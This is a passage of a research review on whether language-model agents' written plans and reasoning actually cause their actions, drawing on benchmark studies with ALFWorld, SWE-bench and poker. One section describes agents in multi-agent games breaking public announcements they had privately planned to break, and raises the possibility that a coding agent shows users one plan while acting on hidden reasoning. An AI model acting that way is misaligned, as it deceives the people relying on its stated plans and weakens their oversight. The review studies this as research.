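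The hierarchical style's success is harder to explain away, because it reached 84% on ALFWorld without repeating the task. However, it uses more model calls and more text than Plan+ReAct. Oota and colleagues point out that more computation does not always bring more success, since search used less text than the hierarchical style on ALFWorld and succeeded more often. The extra calls could still account for part of the hierarchical agent's lead over Plan+ReAct.

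The gain on SWE-bench leaves less to explain. Of the 8 points, 2.4 are there only because Plan+ReAct did worse than no plan. Three attempts without a plan, plus the judge, close almost half of the remaining gap. In the one seed for which Oota and colleagues report the figures, the hierarchical agent completed only about 2 of its 13.7 planned steps per task and finished the whole plan 0.5% of the time, so completing its plans wasn't what made it the best agent on this benchmark.

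When the model chose the style itself, it succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks. Shuffling its choices among the tasks gave about the same success rate, so the choices carried little information about the individual task.

The comparison between Plan+ReAct and plain ReAct is the most relevant to the question of cause, because they differ in whether a plan is in the context. Across the twelve model-benchmark pairs, the plan changed success rates by between −2.4 and +4.4 points, and on Mind2Web it lowered them for all three models. Bad plans don't obviously explain these results. A language model judge gave DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans on ALFWorld an average of 2.84 out of 3, as high as for any of the enforced styles, and the judge's scores barely correlated with success on individual tasks. An unenforced plan seems to have done little to improve success here, though it could still have changed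 the steps the agent took.

### One decision at a time

Agents are much more consistent over a single decision than over a long plan, which gives them many chances to depart from it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. For each move, Wang checked separately whether the stated decision followed from the model's reasoning and whether the action matched the stated decision.

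When a model wrote its decision on a separate labelled line, its action nearly always matched. The two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though DeepSeek-Reasoner's figure covers only the 62% of its replies that contained the label. A cruder method, which searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise", put the mismatch at 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Wang attributes most of that mismatch to the method, which counted the last option mentioned as the decision, even though models often mention options they go on to reject.

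The reasoning was a less reliable guide. To test it, Wang had the models write down their chance of winning, the pot odds (the price of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, then wrote out the rule, which required a raise. It called instead because the hand seemed marginal.

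Errors of this kind made up 11% of Haiku's decisions and 3% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. In all but one of Haiku's 218 errors, its move was more cautious than the rule prescribed. In a further test, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut Haiku's error rate from 14% to 7%. However, Wang's prompt supplied the rule, which ignores most of what a good player considers. Haiku's moves may have reflected a reasonable assessment of the hand that conflicted with the rule it was required to write down. Even so, a reader who relied on the written rule would have mispredicted these moves.

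These results don't carry over easily to plans. In the poker games, the decision and the action appear about a line apart in the same reply, whereas many steps of new material may separate a plan from an action. Matching a plan's lines to dozens of actions is also much harder than the task at which the phrase search failed, and a poor matching method can by itself make a large gap appear between plans and behaviour.

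### Private intentions and public announcements

An agent may write more than one account of what it will do. In *When Agents Lie*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three frontier models play six games in groups over ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private intention, made a public announcement, and then acted.

Agents that broke an announcement had mostly planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, their private text already included the different action in more than 90% of these cases. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, it did so in over 96% of cases in Diners and El Farol. In the usual versions of these games, Diners has people split a bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish, and El Farol has people decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

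Someone who compared these agents' actions only with their announcements would conclude that they don't do what they say, but the agents had usually stated the departure in advance in their private text. A coding agent could in principle show the same pattern if it wrote one plan for the user to approve and worked from different reasoning that the user could not see. An agent that departs from its visible plan is therefore not necessarily improvising.

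The 90% figure covers only broken announcements, so it doesn't measure how often agents carried out their private intentions in general. It also doesn't establish that writing the intention caused the action, since the incentives of the game could have produced both. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on those incentives. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so the rate of plan-following in one kind of task poorly predicts the rate in another.

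In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. This produced payoff gaps of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A similar misunderstanding could arise whenever one model writes a plan and another has to decide how seriously to take it.

### Misreading the situation that a plan refers to

An agent can also try to follow a plan but fail because it misunderstands its surroundings. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which a planner sets a sub-goal and an actor chooses the moves. They used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys and doors. In one Sokoban puzzle, the actor misread a box's position as one column further right than it was. It pushed right twice instead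 of going right and then up, and the box got stuck.

Li and colleagues looked for such cases automatically by having the planner and actor separately describe the same view in a fixed format. In Sokoban, the format covered the number of boxes, targets and completed targets, and what lay on each side of the player. The descriptions differed in at least one detail at 26.5% of handovers when Claude Opus 5 filled both roles, and at 41.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Replacing screenshots with text cut these rates to 9.6% and 2.5%, so difficulty in reading images caused much of the problem.

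Measuring plan adherence mostly fails to detect mismatches. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the actor was pursuing each sub-goal, and 82.9% of the trajectories with perfect adherence still contained at least one mismatch.

Li and colleagues also report that 85% of failed trajectories contained a mismatch and 31% contained a departure from a sub-goal. The 85% figure is weak evidence that mismatches contribute to failure, because at a rate of 26.5% per handover, a run with six independent handovers would contain at least one mismatch 84% of the time, whether or not it failed. Many of the mismatches may also have been harmless, such as a miscount of boxes on the far side of the board.

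Their experiments are more convincing. They kept the view, the sub-goal and the actor the same, and added a few relevant facts about the state of the board. When the sub-goal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol handed control back to the planner in its first response in 94.5% of cases, up from 0.4% without the added facts. When the sub-goal was feasible, 81% of first moves by a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, brought it closer to the sub-goal, up from 32%. Random descriptions and other control text had almost no effect. The same line of a plan can therefore lead to quite different actions, depending on how the actor reads the situation.

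Giving a GPT-5.6 Sol planner and a GPT-5.6 Terra actor a correct description of the state raised success on whole tasks from 47% to 84%. Mismatches between the two fell from 62% to 7% of handovers, but each also had better information, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the two agreeing more often.

The problem probably isn't limited to agents with two roles. The descriptions differed even when the same model filled both roles, and they differed by more than repeated sampling within one role could explain. An agent that writes a plan at step 1 and rereads it at step 40 may also interpret its surroundings differently the second time.

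### Testing a statement that the model can no longer read

In the Plan+ReAct and poker runs, the model could read its own statement when it acted. *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, another ICML 2026 paper, describes a test in which it could not. A model first draws up a causal graph for a type of decision, such as college admissions or loan defaults. The graph shows which factors should matter, which should not, and which information the model should not use. The model then makes individual predictions in fresh prompts that do not contain the graph.

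The test changes factors that should be irrelevant according to the graph and checks whether the predictions stay the same. It also checks whether the model uses information that would become available only after the outcome. The models frequently violated their own graphs, and neither random variation in their output nor instability in the graphs fully explained this. The violations apparently persisted when the prompt included a reminder of the graph.

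Because the graph is absent from the later prompts, it cannot influence the predictions. Any match must come from something that shaped both, such as the model's training. The comparison therefore tests whether the model describes itself accurately, not whether it follows its own instructions.

The same idea would provide a missing baseline for plans. An experimenter could have an agent write a plan for each task, discard it, and run the agent on the task in a fresh context. If these trajectories matched the discarded plans as often as ordinary Plan+ReAct trajectories match their own plans, the ordinary match rate would not be evidence that agents use their plans.

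### Why match rates do not measure influence

Suppose a plan has six steps that the task requires anyway, and the agent takes each one 97% of the time with or without the plan. If the steps are independent, the agent will take all six in 83% of cases, even though the plan has no effect. Suppose another plan has six independent, optional steps, each of which the agent takes 50% of the time without the plan and 80% of the time with it. This plan has a large effect on every step, but the agent will take all six in only 26% of cases. Judging influence by how often the agent follows the whole plan would therefore wrongly rank the first plan above the second. Liu and colleagues' compliance score for coding agents can be misread in the same way unless researchers also vary the plan.

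A plan can also influence an agent by leading it to an observation that makes it depart from the plan. In the earlier example of a crash on 29 February, suppose the agent is about to write the failing test its plan calls for when it finds that the repository already has a disabled test for that date. It re-enables that test instead of writing a new one. A program that matched actions to lines of the plan would record that the agent did not follow its plan. Yet the agent looked through the tests because of the plan, and most users would welcome the change.

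Some scoring methods allow for plan revisions. Oota and colleagues' separate adherence judge, for example, uses the revised plan when an agent has explicitly replaced the original. But if an agent acts differently after a new observation without writing down a revision, the trajectory alone may not show whether it revised the plan or ignored it.

Following a plan perfectly can also be a fault. Without the added facts, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never handed back an impossible sub-goal in its first response. Under Li and colleagues' scoring rules, an actor that keeps pursuing a goal it cannot reach still counts as following its plan.

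## Removing and altering instructed plans in coding agents

An experimenter can test whether a plan causes an agent's actions by changing the plan and keeping the rest of the setup fixed. Liu and colleagues did this with SWE-agent's four-phase plan. They ran SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Mistral's Devstral-small, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each model worked on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified under eight versions of the prompt.

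| Setting | What the prompt tells the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | Change the code so that it meets the requirements in the bug report |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Regression testing | The standard plan, plus running the project's existing tests at the beginning and end |
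| Change summary | The standard plan, plus a written summary of the changes before submitting |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminded | The standard plan, repeated in the context every five steps |

These runs account for 16,000 of the study's 21,120 trajectories. Most of the others are repeats of the standard plan and runs on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Liu and colleagues chose the plans, so a hard bug could not lead to a more thorough plan, as it can when an agent writes its own. Any difference between two settings therefore comes from the change to the prompt or from chance. Even an effect of the prompt change may not come from the plan's content, because changing a prompt can disturb an agent in other ways.

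OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the benchmark checks a fix with tests the agent never sees, regardless of how the agent arrived at the fix. Some of the tests failed before the project's developers fixed the bug and passed afterwards, and others check that the rest of the code still works.

### Scoring compliance

Liu and colleagues label the parts of each trajectory by phase and compute three scores between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out. Order measures how much of the plan it carried out in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does work outside the plan's phases. The overall compliance score is the geometric mean of the three.

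Suppose an agent given the standard plan finds the faulty date function, patches it and submits the patch, without reproducing the bug or validating the fix. It carried out two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. It did those two in the right order, but skipped phases are penalised again in the order score, which is also 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. Its overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

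Useful extra work can also lower an agent's fidelity score. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, although the standard plan did not mention them. Liu and colleagues consider this good practice, but it lowered both models' fidelity. Under the regression-testing plan, which listed these tests, fidelity rose to 1.00 for every model. An agent's score can therefore rise because someone rewrote the plan to describe what the agent already does.

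Compliance was not consistently related to success either. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and R1 complied more in the runs where they resolved the bug (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032). V3 showed no clear difference (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini tended to comply more when it failed, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.285). It often skipped reproducing easy bugs, where the bug report probably contained everything it needed, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Harder bugs may therefore have raised its compliance and lowered its success rate. For Devstral-small and R1, failure may have lowered compliance, since an agent that gets stuck and stops early never reaches validation.

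### Learned workflows as a rival cause

When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan, the agents still followed much of it. Devstral-small started by navigating, and most of its runs went on to reproduction, patching and validation in that order, with some other activity in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often skipping reproduction. V3 and R1 mostly just navigated and patched.

The agents probably learned these habits in training. The runs without a plan measure how closely an agent's trajectory matches a plan it has not read. The studies of self-written plans lacked this baseline. Devstral-small's baseline is high, so most of its compliance with the standard plan is not evidence that the plan influenced it. V3 and R1 rarely completed the full sequence without the plan, so the plan is more likely to be why they reproduced a bug or validated a patch when they were given it.

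All four models resolved fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and substantially larger for the DeepSeek models. It was largest for R1, even though R1 had followed the plan least when given it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can improve an agent's reasoning at individual steps even if the agent does not follow it properly. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models' trajectories became simpler, and the agents often settled on a patch too early.

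Match rates do not measure how much a plan influences a model, so R1's result is less strange than it looks. The plan may have led R1 to validate some patches that it would otherwise have submitted unchecked, while Devstral-small usually validated its patches anyway. If validation helps, removing the plan should reduce R1's performance more than Devstral-small's.

### A prompt change that breaks the agent

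Some of R1's losses came from malformed tool calls and had little to do with how it repaired bugs. R1 wrote the calls as plain text instead of in the format that SWE-agent requires, and repeated the error until the run ended. This happened in 349 cases when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 when it added a summary of changes. If each case is one of the 500 bugs, the rates are about 70% and 83%.

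The agent writes the summary at the end of the job, so asking for one should hardly affect how it looks for a bug. The other three models behaved much as before, but R1 apparently reacted to the changed prompt in a way unrelated to what the new line asked for. Liu and colleagues suspect that R1's reinforcement learning favoured short-term rewards, but they don't test this.

Deleting the whole plan is a larger change than adding a line, so malformed calls may also explain part of R1's loss in that setting. Automatically repairing malformed calls in every setting would test this. Discarding the runs with malformed calls would not be enough, because the bugs in the remaining runs might be easier.

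The breakdowns also affect R1's compliance scores. In its unresolved runs under the regression-testing plan, R1 covered only 21% of the phases on average. A run that ends after a few failed tool calls has little chance to cover the plan's phases, so a low score here doesn't mean that R1 departed from a plan it could have followed.

### Leaving out one phase

Deleting one phase of a plan is a more precise test than deleting the whole plan, because the rest of the text stays in place. Liu and colleagues deleted either the reproduction phase or the validation phase. They did not delete navigation or patching, which agents carry out regardless of the plan.

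This table gives the average scores under three of the altered plans. The first four columns of scores cover runs that resolved the bug.

| Plan | Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall | Overall, unresolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | GPT-5 mini | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| No reproduction | Devstral-small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| No reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
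| No reproduction | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| No validation | GPT-5 mini | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| No validation | Devstral-small | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No validation | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| No validation | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Regression testing | GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
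| Regression testing | Devstral-small | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Regression testing | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Regression testing | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini have low fidelity under the plan without reproduction, partly because they often reproduced the bug anyway. But they did so less consistently than when they had no plan at all. This is probably the study's best evidence that the content of a plan affects what an agent does. In the notation used earlier, for these two models,

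P(reproduce | do(plan without reproduction)) < P(reproduce | do(no plan)).

A learned habit cannot explain this difference, because the model's weights are the same in both settings. The plan did not forbid reproduction, but the agents seem to have skipped it, at least sometimes, because the plan omitted it. A user who approves a plan that omits a useful check might therefore discourage the agent from making it, even if the agent would have made it without any plan.

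Both models also resolved notably fewer bugs under this plan, but only slightly fewer with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse without validation, because it normally uses that phase to catch and improve wrong patches. Removing validation reduced Devstral-small's performance less than removing reproduction did. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. V3 seems to be an exception, since it did only slightly worse without validation but substantially worse without any plan. R1's results under the shortened plans are too affected by malformed tool calls to show whether the conclusion holds for it.

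The missing tests may not have caused the lower success rates. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* looked at six models on SWE-bench Verified and found that each wrote tests about as often on tasks it failed as on tasks it resolved. GPT-5.2 wrote almost no new tests yet performed about as well as the top-ranking agents. Changing the prompts so that agents wrote more or fewer tests did not significantly change success rates. So the shortened plan may have hurt GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small in some other way, such as by disrupting a familiar sequence of work. Or these weaker models may need tests more than stronger ones do.

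### Adding a phase and changing the order

Adding regression tests to the plan barely affected Devstral-small or GPT-5 mini, which already ran them. GPT-5 mini consistently ran them first, while Devstral-small ran them after navigating to the faulty code. V3 did not usually run them, and it resolved fewer bugs under the new plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that running the existing tests early produced so much output that V3 focused on setting up the test environment and on irrelevant results. If so, the added line did change V3's behaviour, mostly through the test output, and V3's low coverage of 0.56 doesn't reflect that influence.

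The reordered plan put patching the bug before writing the reproduction test. V3 often went straight from navigating to patching, as instructed, but it also did this when it had no plan, so this is weak evidence that the plan influenced it. Devstral-small is more informative because its usual order conflicted with the plan, and it still reproduced bugs before patching them.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents choosing an effective workflow over a poor instruction, but habit could produce the same behaviour. One could test this with bugs for which patching first is clearly better, perhaps because a reproduction test takes an hour to run. An agent that judges which order works better should then follow the new plan, while an agent acting from habit should still reproduce the bug first.

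Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini also resolved moderately fewer bugs under the reordered plan. If Devstral-small had ignored the new order completely, the plan should not have reduced its success. Either the plan affected some of its runs, or the conflicting instruction interfered with its work in a way the phase labels don't capture, or the drop was partly chance.

### Reminders every five steps

When SWE-agent repeated the standard plan every five steps, all four models resolved more bugs. V3's compliance with the plan improved, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. The original plan was still in the context, so the reminders gave the agents no new information, unlike reminders given after the software has dropped the plan.

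The gain fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a plan's influence fades over a long run. They report that reminders kept agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. This could explain how success improved without better compliance, because an agent searching the wrong directory is still labelled as navigating.

But the comparison doesn't show whether repeating the bug report, or a line telling the agent to stay on the task, would have worked as well as repeating the plan. An experimenter could insert each of these reminders at the same intervals in separate runs, and also test a reminder of the reordered plan. If the reordered plan made Devstral-small patch before reproducing the bug, the plan's content would clearly be affecting the agent's behaviour. If every reminder raised the success rate equally, the benefit would more likely come from interrupting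 the agent and refocusing it on the bug.

### How much is chance

Given the same prompt, a model can resolve a bug in one run and fail on it in the next. Liu and colleagues measured this by running the standard plan three times. They identified the stable bugs, those that a model resolved in all three runs or in none.

| Model | Stable bugs, out of 500 | Bugs resolved without a plan but not with the standard plan | Of these, stable bugs |
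|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 401 | 34 | 4 |
| Devstral-small | 308 | 28 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 323 | 23 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 287 | 11 | 7 |

V3's results changed between runs on 177 bugs, more than a third of the benchmark, so small differences between plans may be due to chance. V3 resolved 191 bugs under the standard plan and 196 under the reordered one, which Liu and colleagues describe as a slight improvement. But if V3 has between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance of resolving each of the 177 bugs, independently of the others, two runs with the same prompt would typically differ by about nine bugs. A difference of five is therefore very weak evidence that reordering the plan helped.

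Liu and colleagues also report statistically significant differences between repeated runs of the standard plan, using McNemar's test. This test compares the number of bugs resolved only in one run with the number resolved only in the other. Two runs of an unchanged system should rarely differ significantly. If they often did, something beyond ordinary sampling may have changed between runs, and such a change could also make one plan look better than another.

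Restricting the comparison to stable bugs helps, and the main patterns remained, including the benefit of reminders. But three failed runs cannot show that a model is unable to resolve a bug. A model that resolves a bug 20% of the time under any prompt has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and then a 20% chance of resolving it in a single run without the plan. About 10% of such bugs would therefore seem to become solvable when the plan was removed, so forty such bugs would produce about four of these cases, as many as were found for GPT-5 mini or V3.

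Following the plan may still have caused the failure in some of these cases. Liu and colleagues read the trajectories and found that agents with the standard plan had often written an incorrect reproduction test and then repeatedly changed the patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and submitted a correct patch. In the date example, an agent following the plan might write a test that wrongly expects the day after 28 February 2024 to be 1 March, and then keep rejecting correct patches because they fail that test.

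The equivalent cases for the plan without validation are less convincing. Under this plan, Devstral-small resolved 19 stable bugs that it had failed to resolve under the standard plan, GPT-5 mini resolved 7, V3 resolved 5 and R1 resolved 1. But the agents validated their patches in those runs anyway, so skipping validation cannot explain the successes.

### Successes that may come from memory

Liu and colleagues consider it possible that some of the bugs that agents resolved only without a plan were in their models' training data, and they interpret Devstral-small's ability to do without validation in the same way. Memorization would make a plan seem less necessary than it is for unfamiliar bugs.

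To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, whose creators chose code with licences that make it less likely to appear in training data. The models resolved almost none of its 266 Python bugs, so they kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan. On these bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average across the agents. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort navigating and patching repeatedly, without reaching validation.

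These results don't isolate the effect of memory, because the bugs were also harder. The selection also biases the comparison between plans. If researchers keep only bugs that some model has resolved with the standard plan, other plans will tend to look worse on them, and so would a second run of the standard plan. It would have been fairer to select bugs that at least one model had resolved under any of the eight settings, and using newly reported bugs would have controlled for memory more directly.

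### Instructed plans and the agent's own plans

These experiments show that an instructed plan can change an agent's work, at least at the level of phases, but they don't show whether a plan the agent writes for itself has the same influence. A self-written plan usually matches the model's habits, so it may change the agent's behaviour less. But it also contains details about the particular bug, which the agent could rely on more than on a general instruction to navigate and patch.

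In the "no plan" setting, Liu and colleagues deleted the developer's plan but kept the thoughts that the model writes between actions, so an agent could still write out several future steps and follow them. Devstral-small's orderly work without an instructed plan may therefore reflect habit alone, or a habit of writing its own plans and following them.

*Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) tested plans written for each bug. In its method, SAGE, the agent tries to fix the bug, condenses that attempt into a short plan, and starts again with the plan in its context. This consistently raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that agents resolved, across different models. However, the plan includes lessons from the first attempt and its limitations, so the second attempt may succeed because the agent knows more about the bug, whether or not it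 follows the planned steps. Giving other agents the same facts, such as where the fault is and which cases the first patch missed, but no steps could show whether the steps themselves help.

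## Making agents act without reasoning first

An experimenter can delete a developer's plan from a prompt with one edit, but a model's own reasoning is harder to remove because the model may write it again. Researchers therefore change the examples that the model imitates, or force it to begin its reply with an action.

### Changing the thoughts in ReAct's examples

The original ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two worked examples of the kind of task the agent has to do. The examples include thoughts between the actions, such as a remark that the agent has found the spray bottle and should now take it, and the agent copies this pattern. Yao and colleagues reported that PaLM solved 71% of tasks with this prompt and 45% when the examples contained no thoughts.

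Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tried to find out where the gain came from by rewriting the examples' thoughts in several ways. One version gathered all the thoughts at the start of each example. A placebo version replaced them with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another showed failed actions instead of guidance about what to do next. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. They concluded that the content of the thoughts had little effect on performance, and that success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task.

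The same researchers later added a condition without thoughts. This table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved, from *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025).

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts gathered at the start | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
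| GPT-4, March 2023 version | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 |

The GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks and the others attempted 60. The 2024 paper attributes the scores in the third row to the June version of GPT-4, so it is unclear which version produced them.

Three of the four GPT models did slightly better with placebo thoughts than with real ones. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, solving 18 of its 60 tasks with placebo thoughts and 34 with real ones, which does not fit the conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. The June version of GPT-4 did best with no thoughts at all. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, every model scored below 10% in every condition, so little can be learned from comparing the conditions there.

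The evidence about examples is more consistent. When both examples came from a different kind of task, no model solved more than 7% of the ALFWorld tasks. However, an agent could fail under this change because it does not know a command, even if it has worked out what to do. Verma and colleagues replaced the examples of putting an object somewhere with examples of examining one, which may never show the command for putting an object down.

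### Acting with and without a think step

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*. They tested two ordinary language models and two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows success rates in percent with and without ReAct's think step on ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

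| Model | ALFWorld, with | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with | WebShop, without | HotpotQA, with | HotpotQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84 | 76 | 71 | 78 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 84 | 71 | 87 | 31 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 44 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89 | 95 | 76 | 89 | 31 | 44 |

Each figure covers only 55 tasks. If the two runs were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of seven or eight points at a success rate of 80%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16-point gain on WebShop is about twice that size. Removing the think step also may not stop a reasoning model from reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models fall back on their built-in reasoning. On ALFWorld, removing the worked examples had a larger effect than removing the think step. GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5%, and the two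 reasoning models lost about 20 points each.

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, found a clearer benefit from thinking. They also tested an agent that planned only at the first step, and their own method, ReflAct, which asks the agent to describe its situation relative to the goal before each action. These are the success rates, in percent, on 134 ALFWorld tasks.

| Model | No thinking | ReAct | Plan at first step | ReflAct |
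|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

A single plan at the start did as well here as a thought before every action. Oota and colleagues found that a plan added little to an agent that already reasoned at each step. These results are compatible, because a plan can help an agent that would otherwise write nothing but be redundant for one that reasons as it acts. One plan was not enough on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, where Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 14.7% of the time with an initial plan, 14.2% with no thinking and 27.5% with ReAct.

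Agents that wrote thoughts succeeded more often on average, but thinking hurt them on some tasks. Kim and colleagues compared which ALFWorld tasks agents failed with and without thoughts, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. With both models, each agent failed some tasks that the other completed. The success rates imply that the tasks failed only without thoughts outnumbered those failed only with thoughts by 12 for GPT-4o and by 10 for Llama. In one failure, the ReAct agent, which writes thoughts, had taken a soap bottle from a cabinet and put it back. It then wrote a thought that sent it to the same cabinet to look for a bar of soap, although it had already seen that there was none.

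Thoughts also made the choice of action much more definite. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's action probabilities, which is higher when probability is spread over more actions. Entropy averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If Kim and colleagues used natural logarithms, this is like going from three or four equally likely actions to little more than one. A thought can concentrate probability on a bad action as strongly as on a good one.

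ReflAct and ReAct both have the agent write something before each action, yet Llama 3.1 8B solved twice as many tasks with ReflAct as with ReAct. This suggests that what the agent writes can greatly affect its success, although ReflAct's reflections may also differ in length from ReAct's thoughts.

### The total effect of the text

Comparing an agent that writes thoughts with one that does not measures the total effect of the text, which combines its information, the extra computation that goes with writing it, and any disturbance from the change in format. Placebo thoughts help to separate the information from the rest. In the experiments by Bhambri and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus gained 13.3 points from ReAct's thoughts overall:

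56.6 − 43.3 = (56.6 − 30.0) + (30.0 − 43.3) = 26.6 − 13.3.

On these figures, writing uninformative thoughts lowered performance by 13.3 points compared with writing none, and replacing them with informative ones raised it by 26.6. Only removing the thoughts would have shown half of the benefit from their content. Both estimates are approximate, because there were only 60 tasks and the informative thoughts in the examples also taught the model how to do the task.

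The same arithmetic makes GPT-4's result look like weaker evidence against reasoning. The June version lost 33 points when it wrote placebo thoughts, and 10 more than that when it wrote real ones. Most of the loss therefore came from something other than misleading content, perhaps the unusual format, which treats a thought as a kind of action. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem when it made malformed tool calls under some of the altered SWE-agent plans.

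When removing the written reasoning does not change an agent's performance, the task may not have required a plan, or the model may have worked out the same plan without writing it. Testing agents on longer chains of dependent decisions would help distinguish these explanations. If the model is planning silently, its success should fall once the chain is too long for it to work through in one pass. Length should matter much less if each observation already indicates the next action.

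### Training improves the action before the reasoning

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Jingyu Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how the role of reasoning at each step changes as an agent learns. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, a benchmark in which the model calls software functions. Much of the training used successful GPT-5.4 trajectories that included reasoning before each action. They also ran experiments with reinforcement learning and with a Llama model.

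At various points in training, the researchers had the model choose an action twice for the same situation. For the "CoT action", the model reasoned first. For the "prompt action", they began the model's reply with the tag that introduces an action, so it had to choose immediately. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the prompt listed recent observations and actions but not the reasoning behind them, so the prompt action could not draw on earlier thoughts.

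As training went on, actions chosen with and without chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning matched the reference answers more often, and they also agreed with each other more often. CoT actions remained better by about the same margin. The gap also stayed about the same when the agents carried out unseen tasks using only one kind of action. Jingyu Liu and colleagues also compared individual decisions by asking GPT-5.4 which of the two actions was better, and its preference for CoT actions was stable too. Its judgements matched people's in 93 of the 100 cases the researchers checked.

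So training a model to reason before acting also trained it to act well without reasoning. Early in training, for example, an agent fixing the 29 February bug might write a failing test only after reasoning that it needs one. Later, it might write the test with or without that reasoning. The reasoning would look the same in both trajectories, but the agent would need it less in the later one.

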